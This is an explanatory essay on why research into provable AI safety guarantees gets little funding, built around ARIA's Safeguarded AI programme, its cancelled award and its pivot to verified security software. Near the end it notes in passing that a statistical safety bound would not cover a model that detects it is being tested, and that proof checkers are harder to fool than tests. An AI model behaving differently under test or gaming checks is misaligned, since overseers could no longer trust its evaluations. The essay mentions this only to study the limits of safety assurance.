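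ARIA stopped the competition without choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. Over the previous 12 months, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that frontier models would soon acquire many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop, whether or not ARIA paid for them. He had told two colleagues that the competition would probably end with no winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping it immediately, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

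The timetable may also have made the award look less useful. ARIA's other teams were due to specify the mathematical language for models and proofs by September 2026 and to finish building the tools by August or September 2027. The machine-learning team would have had the finished tools for only the last few months of its contract. Dalrymple did not give this as a reason or say that the applications were weak, but his account does not rule out either.

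### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. They were originally for proving things about AI that controls physical systems, but Dalrymple now wanted them to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well. He favoured a formally verified firewall as a first test. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them.

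In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. Ammann's programme team said it had rejected a central assumption of the original plan, that developers might not make the most dangerous kinds of AI openly available. Dalrymple had imagined a secure facility that contained frontier AI and released only narrower products with guarantees. But anyone who has a powerful model can choose not to use such a gatekeeper, so the team decided to strengthen the likely targets instead.

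Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she writes that the tools are fully funded, that some of the money for applications has yet to be allocated, and that the programme will finish at the end of 2027.

On 20 May, ARIA opened a new funding call offering £20 million for verified security software. ARIA argues that attackers currently have the advantage because software has bugs, and that this could change. If a program provably does only what its specification allows, an attacker has no unintended behaviour left to exploit. The argument covers only attacks on the code itself, not tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems or using physical leaks from the hardware. It also depends on the specification being complete, which is why ARIA wanted to pay one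 "red team" to attack whatever the "blue teams" built.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. Each blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and picks a new target. ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. It expected each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. The £20 million would therefore support 6 to 24 people building verified software for about a year.

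The first deadline for proposals was 1 July 2026, and the first projects were due to start in September. ARIA then accepted proposals on a rolling basis. In early December, Ammann's programme was still open to proposals and had not yet announced the winners. Every project has to end by November 2027, so a team that starts in February will have only ten months.

### The same total for a different purpose

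The programme's budget stayed at £59 million after the cancellation. ARIA (2025) gave that total in April 2025, before the cancellation, and the programme's website listed the same figure in June and December 2026.

The programme's purpose has changed. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* describes "bold revisions" to keep its AI programmes up to date while staying true to their original intent. That description fits the tools, which still aim to let people write specifications and check proofs that AI has found, but it fits the planned demonstrations less well. The original plan was to guarantee a limit on the probability of harm from an AI acting in the physical world, whereas the new call is for guarantees about a piece of software that AI only helps to write and prove correct.

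The unchanged total suggests that the £20 million comes out of the £59 million. If so, it and the £18 million make up nearly two-thirds of the programme. The full £59 million is therefore too high an estimate of spending on guarantees for AI behaviour, though some of it should count because the theory and tools could later support guarantees for AI controllers.

The programme will now produce less evidence about two of the three doubts it set out to address. Some may still come from the early application projects. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building tools with industrial partners. If those partners adopt the tools, that would be evidence that customers in at least one industry want AI with guarantees.

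ARIA has also started a related programme, Scaling Trust, which has £49.8 million for tools that let AI agents deal securely with agents they have no reason to trust. Part of that money is for research that turns security observed in tests into provable guarantees. That part will go to three research centres and 4 to 12 smaller teams, at £100,000 to £3 million each.

### Other funders

Most of the other money comes from a few funders. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported research on guaranteed safe AI. ARIA, Coefficient Giving, the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute have supported Scientist AI, and NVIDIA has donated computing resources to it.

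The UK's AI Security Institute has funded research seeking proofs that a safety procedure would work with unlimited resources. The rationale is that formally verifying a real system may be too hard, but a proof that the procedure is sound in principle would still strengthen a safety case. The institute is also one of four funders of Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, along with ARIA, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The project employs about three people.

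In the United States, DARPA funded HACMS, the programme that put verified software in a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The National Science Foundation held a workshop on the science of safe AI, and the *Shallow Review* lists the workshop's report among the handful of outputs for guaranteed safe AI. AI developers fund most of the work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, which improves safety but does not guarantee it.

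Arb Research names the funders of many lines of research but does not compile the amounts they gave, so ARIA's budget shows only part of the total funding. Because the same few funders keep appearing, one funder's change of mind can have a large effect on the field, as ARIA's did in 2025.

### Compared with the rest of AI

ARIA's £59 million averages about £17 million a year over the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. More than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through training. If each of them costs £150,000 a year, which is probably low for staff at AI companies, that work costs at least £75 million a year, more than four times ARIA's average.

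Total investment in AI in 2026 is on track to exceed the yearly output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. If that means $500 billion, ARIA's yearly average is less than 1/20,000 of it.

This ratio is a poor measure of whether the research is underfunded, because much of the investment in AI pays for chips and data centres, which mathematicians hardly need. The headcounts are a better guide, even though they are uncertain by a factor of ten.

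### Doubt that guarantees are possible

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wrote that little effort went into quantitative guarantees because people commonly thought the methods would either fail or take too long and be worth too little compared with using frontier models directly.

This is an advocate's account of what other people think, so it doesn't establish how many funders decided for this reason. Critics such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds have set out the doubts themselves in detail, and two large groups of experts concluded in 2026 that current methods can't give strong assurances about frontier models.

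Doubt about whether the research will succeed would not alone stop every funder, because a small chance of a large benefit can be worth paying for. A £20 million project with a 1% chance of success breaks even on average if success is worth £2 billion. To justify spending nothing, a funder would have to think the chance was far smaller, or that success would mean a guarantee for a system few people wanted to use.

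### Slow results and fast-moving models

Formal verification has been slow. The verified microkernel seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or around 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying the 16,000-line toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt on its own would take more than 45 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

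AI developers release new models much more often than every three years, so a researcher who spends that long proving something about one model will probably finish after its users have moved on to another.

Dalrymple gave fast progress as the reason for cancelling ARIA's award. It is a reasonable guess that fast progress affects other funders too, but only ARIA's case is documented. It should discourage some projects more than others, because a proof about the weights of one model loses its value when that model is retired, while a proof checker or a good specification for a power grid stays useful.

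### Leaving the work to AI

One reason to fund little of this research is that AI may soon do cheaply what funders would otherwise pay people to do for years. ARIA's decision is again a documented example, since Dalrymple expected the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive "by default".

Some evidence supports his view. In a test with 12,504 formal specifications, ordinary language models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a system for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. However, somebody had already written the specification for every task.

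This explanation also fits the dates poorly. Funding was already low in early 2024, when Dalrymple still thought the machine-learning work needed a dedicated team. The expectation that AI would do the work changed how ARIA spent its money, but not the total. It may since have persuaded other funders to wait, but that is conjecture.

AI developers might eventually pay for part of the work because it could help them train their models. Dalrymple points out that they need difficult new training tasks, and that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests because the model has to show that its code works in every case. A company that trains models with proof checkers would improve the tools for guarantees even if it had no interest in offering guarantees itself. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source partly to encourage this.

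### Weak commercial reward

A company that sells a chatbot earns money when the chatbot is useful. Customers can judge that for themselves, but they can't tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion. If a guarantee also requires restricting what the system may do, the company loses sales on top of paying for the research.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raised the second cost by asking what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would cover if it meant using powerful AI only for tasks with formally verifiable answers. The percentages in Dalrymple's game are only assumptions about a similar quantity. The question matters a great deal to investors, and the cancelled parts of ARIA's programme might have helped answer it.

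Another difficulty is that the benefits go to everyone. ARIA puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year, attributes 30% to 40% of it to attacks on code alone, and concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The estimate is crude because it starts from a 2019 figure and assumes that nearly all such attacks would stop. But even if it is 100 times too high, the benefit would be £10 billion a year, and the company that wrote the proofs would collect only a small part of it. Economists would expect private firms to spend too little in this situation and would see a reason for public funding.

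This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is why AI companies fund so little of the research. It also doesn't explain why charities and governments, which don't need a profit, have spent so little.

### No legal demand for a number

Aircraft makers calculate failure probabilities partly because regulators ask for them. A similar requirement for AI would create customers for this research.

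The wording of existing rules suggests that demand for quantitative guarantees is weak. The European Union's code of practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define the term. California's SB 53 sets a minimum size for a catastrophe but describes the likelihood only as a "foreseeable and material risk". Neither phrase sets a maximum probability, so a developer could respond to both with a qualitative argument.

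The lack of a legal requirement for quantitative guarantees may reduce funding for this research, but that is conjecture. The lack of research could instead explain the lack of a requirement, since legislators can hardly require a guarantee that nobody knows how to produce. If they asked for a failure rate of one in a billion for dangerous advice from chatbots, companies would have to withdraw their products or make up the figure. Aviation regulators could set numerical targets because engineers could measure how often pumps and valves failed.

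A law could start by requiring something already possible, such as a statistical upper bound on the rate of a precisely defined failure over a published set of situations, with an independent laboratory doing the sampling. Developers would then have a reason to fund better methods, which would support a lower figure for the same cost. The bound would not cover attacks or a model that detects that it is being tested, so legislators would have to avoid treating it as a certificate of overall safety.

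### Too few teams that can use the money

ARIA's experience suggests that a shortage of suitable teams also limits funding. It offered £18 million and expected to choose nobody, and five months after the first deadline of its £20 million call, it was still looking for teams.

The work requires people who understand formal proof, machine learning and the field of application. Few people understand all three, and those who do can probably earn far more at an AI company. ARIA's rules also restricted the £18 million to UK non-profits that could raise outside money within about three months.

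If this is right, larger grants would at first mostly raise salaries, and funders would do better to pay for doctorates and small projects that train people. But the evidence is thin. ARIA attributes the failed competition to progress in AI, and it may have kept the later call open to receive good ideas as they appeared.

### The case for spending little

Funders may also be right to spend little on this research. Money for safety is limited, and funding guarantees leaves less for finding dangerous behaviour in the models people use today. Researchers cannot produce a useful guarantee for a frontier model now, and Dalrymple estimated that the common view was that it would take 30 years. If the danger comes within five years, the results will arrive too late.

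Waiting could also make the work cheaper. Suppose verifying 1,000 lines of code costs £1 million today and AI halves the cost every year. A funder who waits two years could verify 4,000 lines for the same money. Where guarantees already work, as for software and simple controllers, the companies and agencies that need them can pay for them as ordinary engineering rather than as AI safety.

These arguments are convincing for some projects. A large programme to prove theorems about all the weights of today's frontier models would probably waste most of its money, because the methods are far from working at that scale and the models will soon be obsolete. ARIA applied the same logic when it stopped paying for abilities that it expected AI companies to develop anyway.

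The reasons to delay funding are much weaker for the parts of this research that AI progress does not make cheaper. People still have to settle what counts as harm, collect evidence that a world model is right, and build tools for checking what an AI has proved. This work takes years and depends on agreement between people, so it is better to start before the proofs become cheap. The field is also small, and when only a few dozen people work on a problem, the next ten may well find something important that nobody has tried.

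The timing argument can also support spending more. If AI soon writes most new software, the amount of unchecked code will grow quickly, and anyone who wants to verify it will need specifications and tools straight away. ARIA's cybersecurity projects should provide some evidence by the end of 2027. If small teams with AI can verify software many times faster than the seL4 developers did, and the red team can't break that software, the high cost of proof will no longer be a good reason to limit funding.
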